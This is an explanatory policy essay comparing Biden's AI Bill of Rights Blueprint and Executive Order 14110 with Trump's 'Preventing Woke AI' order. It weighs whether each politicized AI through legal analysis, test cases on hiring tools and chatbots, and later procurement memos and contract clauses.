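# Were Biden's AI equity directives as politicizing as Trump's "Preventing Woke AI" order?

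## The directives and the claim that they mirror each other

US presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both told federal agencies which values should govern artificial intelligence. Biden's White House called for equity and protection against discrimination by automated systems in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, and in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed a year later. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. In July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets agencies buy only large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on race, sex and gender.

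Biden's directives and Trump's order are hard to compare because they differ in legal force and do not concern quite the same technology. Critics who say both presidents politicized AI understate this difficulty, as do partisans who say only the other side's president did.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. No statute gives the president a general power to issue one, but everyone accepts that the power exists, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction for Congress. An order has the force of law only if its authority comes from the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated to the president. In the classic case, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to head off the effects of a strike. The Supreme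 Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which still guides the courts, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

A president can usually tell agencies how to run themselves but needs a statute to put new duties on private firms. Biden's AI order did both. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), drew this distinction in his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thought the order was legally sound where it dealt with the government's own use of AI, but he objected to requiring developers of the most powerful models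 to report on their training and testing. Biden based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to keep defense supplies flowing.

A court can also strike down an executive order for violating the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and any later president can revoke it with a signature.

### Why purchasing gives a president influence

Trump's order covers what agencies buy, not what companies may sell, but its backers expected it to affect more than government purchases. Christopher Rufo, a conservative strategist who helped administration officials define "woke AI", argued in City Journal that because the federal government is often the largest customer of the big technology firms, its contract terms will shape what they build. A developer could make a separate version for agencies, but a firm with one main model has a reason to adjust the model itself. At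 the signing, Trump also encouraged all American companies, not just contractors, to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, as reported in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

Commentators disagree about how much pressure the order puts on companies. In WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story, former Biden official Jim Secreto called it a "softer but still coercive route" compared with direct regulation. Chilson called the order "pretty light touch" because a company can largely satisfy it by disclosing how it steers its model.

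In a dispute that did not arise under the woke AI order, the Department of War ended its contracts with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, after Anthropic had set conditions on the use of its models. The department also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, forbids any federal contractor to work with the company in any capacity. The free speech group FIRE, in a statement quoted by Reason (2026), called the dispute a test of whether government can "weaponize its contracting power". According to BCLP, a law firm that worked on a brief for Anthropic's side, by late April a California district court had temporarily blocked one of two such designations and the government had appealed; Anthropic was contesting the other in a Washington appeals court. Any company negotiating with the government over a contract faces the threat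 that the government will not only refuse to buy from it but also forbid its other customers to deal with it.

### The sequence, 2022 to 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released the Blueprint on October 4, 2022, after a year of consultations. In their announcement, office officials Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer listed five "common sense protections": safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to the automated system. Under the Blueprint, algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated systems treat people in protected groups differently, or affect them unequally, without justification. The Blueprint was not binding, and the office offered it to project managers in charge of new AI products as a checklist and to policymakers as material for future laws.

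Biden signed EO 14110 on October 30, 2023, to give the whole government one approach to AI, from weapons risks to jobs. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens with eight principles. Safety and security come first, and equity and civil rights come fourth, with a reference to the Blueprint. Equity was one part of a very long document, in which Chilson counted 136 tasks for agencies in just under 20,000 words.

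On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked EO 14110 as one of 78 items listed in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It appears between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on West Bank sanctions. Trump gave no reason specific to AI. His opening paragraph first discusses "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual name for programs meant to widen the representation of disadvantaged groups, and then immigration and climate policy.

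On January 23, Trump gave a reason specific to AI in EO 14179, writing that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). He defined neither phrase. The order's operative sections gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American dominance in AI and told them to find and undo any agency actions under EO 14110 that stood in the way.

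That plan appeared on July 23, 2025, and Trump signed EO 14319 the same day. The order takes up three pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's, and deals only with keeping agencies from buying language models whose developers have built ideological judgments into the answers. Trump used DEI as his main example, and his illustrations included the non-white Founding Fathers produced by Google's Gemini image generator. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he also wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

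A year later the hesitation had weakened. On July 1, 2026, the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy under which companies could be violating the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices if their chatbots' responses reflect "ideological objectives" (Rozen and Godoy, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, 2026). The policy would apply to companies that sell nothing to the government.

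### The symmetry argument

The symmetry argument is that the Biden and Trump directives are the same kind of act, because each uses federal power to press one side's values on AI. The best version rests on a premise that both sides have stated. Biden wrote in EO 14110 that AI reflects the principles of the people who build and use it. Rufo wrote that AI companies have to choose values and can only decide which ones. If they are right, AI without values is impossible, and a president who asks for "equitable" or "neutral" AI is asking for a particular set of values.

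Both presidents presented their directives as common sense. Biden's officials described their protections that way, and Trump promised to restore "common sense" to government in the order that revoked Biden's. But Americans have argued for decades over whether fairness means the same rules for everyone or comparable results across groups, and a president who writes either answer into federal policy has taken a side. Neither president waited for Congress to settle the question. On this account, anyone who faults Trump because government should not choose the values of AI must also fault Biden, and supporting such directives from one's own side makes it easier for the other side to issue them.

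R Street, a free-market think tank, comes close to this position. It criticized both the Trump order and the Blueprint's equity agenda, and warned that definitions would shift from one administration to the next. But it considered state laws that follow the Blueprint a more serious threat than anything in Trump's order.

The argument doesn't require the two sets of directives to be equally harmful. Someone can accept that Biden and Trump did the same kind of thing and still think one of them did far more of it.

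### Three rival answers

Many of Trump's critics say that only his order is ideological. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) contrasts a Biden order that sought accountability for unlawful discrimination with a Trump order that imposes a largely undefined ideological filter. Markey (2025), a Democratic senator, urged Google's parent company to fight the order, arguing that government should not use its purchasing to push companies toward political viewpoints. These critics reason that discrimination is already illegal, so a president who enforces the ban is not taking sides. The argument holds only to the extent that "equity" in the Biden documents meant what the law already required.

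Conservative writers argue that Biden's directives were the ones that politicized AI. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a media watchdog's project, counted equity itself among the "radical ideas" behind Biden's AI policy. The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, had instead objected to the influence of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement some of whose members fear that AI could end humanity. By the magazine's account, one of the movement's leaders had become head of AI safety at the federal standards agency. For those who see Biden's directives this way, Trump has merely removed a bias. That view assumes there is a neutral position to return to, which is hard to reconcile with Rufo's own remark that a choice of values is inevitable.

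A third group denies that the two are comparable. A program that screens tenants or ranks job applicants helps make decisions about people, and American law has long forbidden some such decisions, whether or not a computer is involved. A chatbot that answers a question about history produces text. On this view, regulating discriminatory decisions is different from regulating what a model says, and the dangers are different too. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, drew on something like this distinction when she said that there is no such thing as woke AI, only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people.

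The distinction is clear in some cases but not in others. If an employer asks a language model to rank résumés, for example, the model's words are the decision. A difference in kind also doesn't settle which act is worse. A defender of Trump's order could accept the distinction and still argue that a rule on everyone's hiring software costs businesses more than a condition on a government contract.

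### What "politicizing" means, and five tests

Part of the disagreement is over what "politicizing" means. If it means bringing a president's own priorities to AI, every president does it, and Stewart Gloster (2025), a former White House cyber official, calls that normal in *Trump's Order Against 'Woke AI' Will Create Real Harm*. She objects instead to removing scientific foundations from federal policy. Chilson objected that Biden had gone around Congress, which a president could do even for a cause everyone shares. The Brookings commentary focuses on vagueness, because developers must guess what officials will count as woke. Secreto worries about the state using its power against disfavored opinions. Sometimes people mean little more than tone, such as Trump's talk of "woke Marxist lunacy" at the signing.

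Five questions separate these meanings. A yes to any of them counts toward the charge of politicizing, though not always with the same weight.

1. Does the directive name a contested political view? A ban on buying software that "promotes socialism" names one. A ban on buying software that leaks passwords does not.
2. Does it reach what a model says? A rule that chatbots must give both sides of the abortion debate does. A rule that a mortgage program may not charge Black borrowers more for the same risk does not.
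3. Does it bind private developers? If the postal service will buy only electric vans, carmakers can go on selling gasoline ones to everybody else; a ban on gasoline vans takes that choice away. In between lies jawboning, informal government pressure on private companies to change or suppress speech.
4. Does it go beyond existing law? A president who tells officials to enforce the housing discrimination laws against landlords with screening software adds nothing to those laws. A president who orders every landlord to publish the software's error rate, with no statute behind him, does.
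5. Does it leave officials to define the line? Anyone can check a limit of two wrong answers in a hundred. Whether a model is "fair" depends on who is asked.

The last question troubled some people under both presidents. FIRE's head, Greg Lukianoff, told a House subcommittee in February 2024 that a panic over AI could let a few Americans decide for everyone which ideas are permissible in the name of "safety" or "alignment". A year and a half later, R Street quoted him making much the same point about who decides what Trump's principles mean.

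A directive can pass some of these tests and fail others. A president who made every developer report the size of its computers, without a statute, would bind private firms and exceed the law while taking no side in any political dispute. One who refused to buy chatbots that praise the opposing party would be taking a political side, but without binding private firms or exceeding the law. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein reached a similarly mixed verdict on the Trump order, in a summary that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025). He judged the order likely constitutional and its principles reasonable, if imperfectly put, but he called the whole a strange blend of technocratic policy and "MAGA rhetoric".

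## What the texts require

Trump and Biden both built on Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020 (Federal Register, 2020). It set nine principles for civilian agencies that design, buy or use AI. Their systems had to be accurate, secure and understandable, and agencies had to keep testing them. Agencies also had to show "due respect for our Nation's values" and follow the laws on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Trump did not explain which values he meant, and nothing in the order concerns equity between groups or DEI.

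Biden kept the 2020 order. His science office called the Blueprint "fully consistent" with the order's principles, and EO 14110 gave new chief AI officers duties that Trump had created. Trump then presented EO 14319 as building on the 2020 order too. Biden made the order's loose language on civil rights more specific, and Trump did the same with its language on accuracy. This gives the symmetry argument some support, but it doesn't establish how far each president went.

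### The Blueprint

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. It defines algorithmic discrimination to include "unjustified different treatment or impacts", and the protected characteristics include disability and veteran status as well as race and sex. "Impacts" brings in what lawyers call disparate impact, where a rule or tool that is neutral on its face produces worse results for a protected group. "Unjustified" leaves room for a tool whose unequal results have a good reason. The office added that algorithmic discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances, so it wasn't claiming that all of it was already illegal.

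The office worded its recommendations with "should" throughout. It wanted developers and users of these systems to carry out "proactive equity assessments" at the design stage, train on representative data and look for proxies, such as a postal code that can stand in for race. It also wanted them to test for disparities before and after launch and publish the results where possible.

The contested part is the definition of equity. It begins with the "consistent and systematic fair, just, and impartial treatment of all individuals", which few Americans would oppose. The next sentence adds that fair treatment must take into account the status of people in underserved communities, including Black and Latino people, religious minorities, LGBTQI+ people and rural residents. Anyone who thinks impartiality means ignoring group membership will reject that sentence.

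The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding. In a disclaimer on the second page, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated that the paper was not US government policy, did not change how any statute should be read and created no legal rights. The office also acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws.

The Blueprint touches on speech mainly through examples. In one, a social media platform's moderation software silenced Black users who quoted racist messages to criticize them. The office objected that the software had removed too much speech.

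### Executive Order 14110: who "shall" and who is "encouraged"

Biden made equity official policy in section 2(d) of EO 14110, where he wrote that AI policies "must be consistent with my Administration's dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". Agencies "shall" adhere to this principle, but only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". He also called for holding developers and users of AI to standards against "unlawful discrimination and abuse". Throughout the order, equity is the aim, but officials are usually required to act against unlawful discrimination.

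The text in the Federal Register gives the following instructions on equity, discrimination and model outputs.

| Section | Who | Verb | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Attorney General | shall | Support enforcement of existing civil rights laws; report on AI in sentencing, bail, policing and prisons |
| 7.2(a) | Agencies | shall | Use their civil rights offices against "unlawful discrimination and other harms" in federal programs and benefits |
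| 7.2(b) | Health and agriculture secretaries | shall | Publish a plan and guidance on automated benefits systems, including analysis of whether outcomes are equitable |
| 7.3(a) | Labor secretary | shall | Publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in hiring with AI |
| 7.3(b) | Two financial regulators | encouraged to consider | Require the firms they oversee to check lending models for disparities and reduce bias in automated appraisals |
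| 7.3(c) | Housing secretary | shall | Issue guidance on tenant screening and on advertising for housing and credit |
| 7.3(c) | Consumer finance regulator | encouraged | Issue the same kind of guidance |
| 8(b)(i)(C) | Health department task force | shall | Write a plan that covers "equity principles" in health AI |
| 10.1(b)(iv) | Office of Management and Budget | shall | Set required practices for agencies, including "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts" |
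| 10.1(b)(viii)(B) | Office of Management and Budget | shall recommend | Testing and safeguards for the outputs of generative AI |

Biden's definition of "agency" excludes the independent regulators, which are designed to have some independence from the president. This explains most of the places where he encouraged action instead of requiring it. Even where he used "shall", he was addressing officials, who mostly had to produce documents such as guidance, a plan or a report. The lending clause came closest to changing how private firms run their models, but in it he only encouraged regulators to consider acting.

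The health clause is a good example of how much "equity" can cover. The task force had a year to write a strategic plan, "possibly including regulatory action". Biden's equity principles included using data broken down by population, training on representative samples and monitoring models for bias. People of any political view would object to a diagnostic program that misses more disease in women than in men. The benefits clauses are harder to defend as mere law enforcement, because Biden asked officials to analyze whether automated systems "achieve equitable and just outcomes", and no statute defines an equitable outcome.

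Section 10.1(b)(iv) has the most force. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out presidential orders, to set minimum practices for any government use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden named the Blueprint as one source for these practices, which included assessing and mitigating disparate impacts, public consultation, notice and human review of adverse decisions. The Blueprint was not binding, but this section made part of it compulsory for federal agencies, subject to the words "where appropriate". Biden also left out the Blueprint's qualifier "unjustified" when referring to disparate impacts.

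### How close Biden's order came to controlling speech

The best place to look for speech control in EO 14110 is section 10.1(b)(viii)(B), in which Biden told OMB to give agencies recommendations on testing generative AI and on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". The same clause covers child sexual abuse material and fake intimate images of real people, which are easy to recognize, but "misleading" and "inflammatory" outputs are harder to identify. The order doesn't define either word, so an official who disliked a chatbot's answers on immigration could have called them misleading or inflammatory.

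Biden planned to use purchasing, too. Section 10.1(d)(ii) required OMB to develop a way to ensure that contracts for AI systems matched its guidance, which was to include the recommendations on outputs. A federal contract could therefore have included a clause about inflammatory outputs. Still, Biden asked only for recommendations on outputs, although his order used the word "requirement" elsewhere, and he named no political view that an output must avoid.

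Biden's directives also applied to private developers. Section 3(d) defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs". Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government and describe what they had done to improve those results. Together, these sections could have obliged a company to tell the Commerce Department how often its model produced discriminatory text and what it had changed.

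The reporting duty was a real but narrow intrusion on paper. It applied to models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health, and at first to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data). Until the government's standards institute had written its testing guidance, Biden asked specifically for results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence events, but not on discrimination. A company that reported a bad result did not have to change its model's answers.

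### Executive Order 14319: the preamble and the instructions

Trump's preamble was more partisan than Biden's, but his instructions were much milder than his preamble. In section 1, which explains the order's purpose, he called DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort AI. He counted suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex as DEI, and most people oppose both. But he also included "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Critical race theory is an academic school that studies how law and institutions sustain racism, and unconscious bias is a subject of ordinary psychological research. The text doesn't distinguish between a model that explains such ideas and one that promotes them.

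The commands begin in section 3. As printed in the Federal Register, it spells out the two conditions for purchases, which Trump called the Unbiased AI Principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not slant their responses toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

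The preamble to Trump's order affects how its rules will be read, because the neutrality principle itself refers to DEI. Section 2 defines "agency" and "LLM" but not DEI or ideology, so an official who needs to know what counts as DEI will go back to the list in the preamble, which includes systemic racism.

Other parts of the order soften the ban considerably. It covers only judgments that developers encode on purpose, so it doesn't cover a slant that a model picked up from its training data. In section 4, Trump told OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle through disclosure. A vendor can disclose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), its specifications or its test results, and OMB should avoid demanding the model's internal parameters where practicable. Read literally, that would let an agency buy a model with progressive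 or conservative leanings if the vendor declared them. The order doesn't let vendors meet the truth-seeking principle through disclosure. OMB also had to allow for technical limits, avoid being too prescriptive and make exceptions for national security systems.

Trump's order requires each new contract for a language model to make the vendor pay decommissioning costs if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time. The order sets no limit on those costs, and Biden attached no comparable penalty to his equity clauses. Because the standard is unclear and the potential bill is unknown, a company has good reason to avoid anything close to a violation, even if the disclosure rule would probably protect it.

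### Case one: a hiring tool with unequal pass rates

Suppose 100 people from each of two racial groups apply for a job, and a screening program passes 60 from the first group and 42 from the second. The ratio of the second group's pass rate to the first's is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines dating from 1978, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the program would have had to pass 48 people from the second group.

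A low ratio is grounds for an inquiry but does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute on job discrimination, now sets a three-step test. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. Under this test, a typing test for typists could be lawful even with a ratio of 0.70, while a program that scores applicants by their postal code probably would not be.

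Under the Blueprint, the developer and the employer should have tested for the gap before launch and looked for its cause, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Under EO 14110, the answer depends on who is hiring. The order adds no duties for a private employer without federal contracts, though Title VII already applies. A federal contractor gets guidance from the labor secretary. A federal agency that uses the tool must assess and mitigate the disparity, and the order doesn't limit this duty to "unjustified" disparities. Title VII allows a job-related test if no equally good alternative exists, but the order, read alone, could push an agency to shrink the gap anyway. However, the order requires these steps only "where appropriate," so the agency could decide not to take them.

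EO 14319 probably doesn't apply, because an ordinary scoring program is not a language model. Trump did let agency heads consider extending his principles to other kinds of AI. If the agency had bought a language model to rank résumés, the order would apply, but it still wouldn't require anyone to calculate the ratio. The developer might violate the order by making a hidden adjustment to equalize pass rates, because Trump counted "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as DEI.

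Trump dealt with the ratio itself in a different order, EO 14281 (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Federal Register, 2025). He declared disparate-impact liability unconstitutional and told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing every statute that includes it, naming the relevant part of Title VII. For hiring tools, that order is the proper counterpart to Biden's equity clauses, and comparing EO 14110 only with the woke AI order omits it.

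### Existing law or ideology?

Disparate impact entered job discrimination law in 1971, when the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with the work, and both kept out Black workers. The Court held that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed it. Five months before EO 14110, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, published *Title VII and AI* (2023), guidance on how the doctrine applies to hiring software. The guidance presented the doctrine's requirements as existing rules. On this history, Biden was asking officials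 to apply existing law.

Opponents reply that the doctrine forces employers to think about race. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes this case in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was illegal discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may well feel the same pressure to change the numbers. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional and that the law should cover only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Employers would only need to show that a practice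 rationally serves a valid business purpose.

The worry about pressure is reasonable, but Trump's description of the law is inaccurate. He wrote in EO 14281 that any difference in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, while the Office of Legal Counsel sets out the same three-step test, under which an employer can answer the charge. In a July 2026 rebuttal, summarized in the law firm Husch Blackwell's bulletin *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), former EEOC leaders argued that Title VII has banned practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities since 1964, and that the ban doesn't mention motive. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair and one of that group, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that a résumé scorer, like any other screening device, is judged under the law by whether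 it measures what the job requires.

As of early December 2026 the statute is unchanged, but the federal government has largely stopped using it in this way. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Private plaintiffs can still sue, as can state agencies under their own laws. Husch Blackwell reminds employers that a Justice Department opinion does not amend Title VII or bind the courts.

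Biden's hiring clauses mostly rested on a statute, which clears them on the fourth test, but the idea behind them remained politically contested. The agency requirement went further because it covered every government use of AI that affected people's rights. Congress put disparate impact into employment law but, as the Office of Legal Counsel points out, never added it to Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. Trump took a side at least as clearly when he told officials to stop enforcing part of a statute.

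### Case two: a chatbot and a question about lending

If an employee at a federal agency asks the agency's chatbot whether lending in America is systemically racist, no one gets or loses a loan because of the reply.

The Blueprint barely applies, since a general answer to a staff member does not decide anyone's access to credit. It would clearly apply to a model that approved mortgages. EO 14110 applies only through OMB's recommendations on misleading or inflammatory outputs. An official could stretch those words to cover a flat yes or a flat no, but the order itself contains no preferred answer.

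EO 14319 applies directly, because it concerns answers to such questions. Under its truth-seeking principle, a good reply would describe the record of lenders refusing loans in Black neighborhoods, the present gaps in approval rates, and the dispute over how much of those gaps income and credit history explain. The neutrality principle causes more difficulty, because Trump named systemic racism as a DEI concept, so affirming that it exists invites suspicion that denying it does not. A developer who secretly trained a model to deny that systemic racism exists would break the principle just as surely, but the order gives no such example.

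Even a yes would not automatically breach the contract. If the employee had asked for the best argument that lending is systemically racist, the user-prompt exception would cover the reply. If the developer had disclosed that its model treats systemic racism as an established fact, that disclosure would satisfy the neutrality requirement, though an official could still object that the claim is untrue. If the answer only reflected the training data, no one would have encoded it intentionally. The agency would have to determine whether any of these applied before it could end the contract and bill the vendor.

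### The five tests applied

The ratings in the table cover only the wording of the three texts, and OMB's later memos narrowed or filled in some of that wording. A rating of "Partly" for EO 14110 often means that its binding clauses pass a test but its statements of purpose do not.

| Test | Blueprint | EO 14110 | EO 14319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name a contested political view? | Partly: its definition of equity takes group status into account | Partly: it makes equity official policy, but most commands concern unlawful discrimination | Yes: it names DEI as a dogma, in the operative text as well as the preamble |
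| Does it reach what a model says? | Hardly: it mainly concerns decisions about people | Weakly: recommendations on outputs, and possible reporting of discriminatory ones | Yes: model answers are its subject |
| Does it bind private developers? | No | Yes on safety reporting; on equity, at most through guidance and contracts | Only if they sell language models to agencies |
| Does it go beyond existing law? | Yes, as a proposal without legal force | Partly: it mostly relies on existing discrimination law, but its disparate-impact duty for agencies is wider | Yes: it adds a new condition to federal purchases |
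| Does it leave officials to define the line? | Yes, in principle: "equity" and "unjustified" are open terms, though no one enforces them | Yes: "equitable outcomes", "misleading", "inflammatory" | Yes: "ideological", "objectivity", "DEI"; disclosure reduces the risk for vendors |

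## What was done under the directives, and whether models changed

In July 2023, before Biden issued his executive order on AI, seven developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test their models for societal risks "such as bias and discrimination" and to prioritize research on avoiding both. The document did not describe what a fair model would look like, and no official could penalize a company for falling short. Most of it dealt with security, outside testing and labels for AI-generated content. The White House was informally pressuring firms it had little power to regulate, but it did not ask them to make their models give particular answers.

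### Biden's rules for agencies

In March 2024, OMB issued binding rules on how agencies should carry out EO 14110. By December 1 of that year, any agency using AI that affected people's rights had to assess the tool's impact on equity and fairness and mitigate algorithmic discrimination. An agency that couldn't do so had to stop using the tool or get a waiver from its chief AI officer. An agency using the hiring program from case one would have had to look into the 0.70 ratio.

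OMB did much less to carry out the order's vaguer language on outputs. It encouraged agencies to ask vendors for test results on risks such as "misleading" or "inflammatory" text, but it didn't make this a condition of sale. A second memo that autumn covered purchasing.

The 2024 guidance also prompted agencies to publish more detail about their AI systems, according to Hickok (2026) in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. By early 2025 they had listed 2,133 uses, not counting those of the military and intelligence agencies. The Trump administration removed this information from AI.gov, though OMB later kept the requirement to publish an annual list.

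Trump's OMB replaced both Biden memos on April 3, 2025, only about four months after the December deadline. That is too soon to tell whether the equity rules made federal systems fairer or pushed agencies to adjust results by race, as critics of disparate impact feared. The new memos dropped the separate equity assessment but kept impact assessments, testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that significantly affect civil rights, credit or employment.

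### OMB's memo on the Unbiased AI Principles

OMB issued its instructions for Trump's order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo dated December 11. The memo restates the order's neutrality principle almost word for word, but it shortens "ideological dogmas such as DEI" to "ideological dogmas" and doesn't mention DEI anywhere else. A contracting officer who reads only the memo has no list of suspect ideas, although the order still contains one.

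Most of the memo is about paperwork. For every language model it buys, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document, such as a model card, on training, risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for system prompts, content filter details, bias test results, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. OMB adjusted its demands to how the model is used, noting that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

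OMB's memo told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The requirements applied immediately to new solicitations, and agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. For existing contracts, OMB asked agencies to make changes only "to the extent practicable", and before extending them. It exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

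Hickok, whose organization campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, thinks the memo requires too little of vendors, which is almost the opposite of the fear that the order would let officials dictate answers. Vendors can do their own testing, and OMB set no minimum level of detail for the documents. She notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without a system card and later published one with little detail on how the company had dealt with political bias.

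### From the memo to contract language

The Energy Department went further than OMB in its instructions to contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 8, 2026). Under its contract clause, a model may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". Unlike Trump's order, the clause makes no exception for a slant that the vendor disclosed or didn't intend. If the chatbot in case two gave an unqualified yes on systemic racism because of a slant in its training data, its developer would have a defense under the order but perhaps not under this clause.

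Contractors must also test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", check compliance every year and fix problems at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, record the failure in their performance history or end the contract. The clause does not apply to the large contracts for managing and operating the department's sites.

The same instructions, though they carry out the order against woke AI, keep a milder form of the concern with unequal treatment that Biden's officials called equity. Before buying AI, program offices must consider its civil rights implications and decide what bias testing it needs. The department's definition of bias refers to the government's "obligation to serve all citizens equitably".

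The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, wrote three versions of its clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), explains that the June version removed those words but made the duty stricter. The final version took effect on October 19 and is described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

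| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names DEI | Yes | No | No |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Ensure" compliance with both | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Bans encoding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |
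| Government may run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Industry objections probably account for much of this retreat. GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, many about open models and who is responsible for a model that someone else built. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition whose members said they could not generally "guarantee model neutrality". A company that resells another firm's model can't retrain it, and may not know how the developer shaped its answers. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

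The government kept the right to suspend a model at any time and to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the final clause doesn't explain. Contractors must still hand over documents related to the Unbiased AI Principles on request. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the changes as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected the shorter clause to do less harm but thought an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

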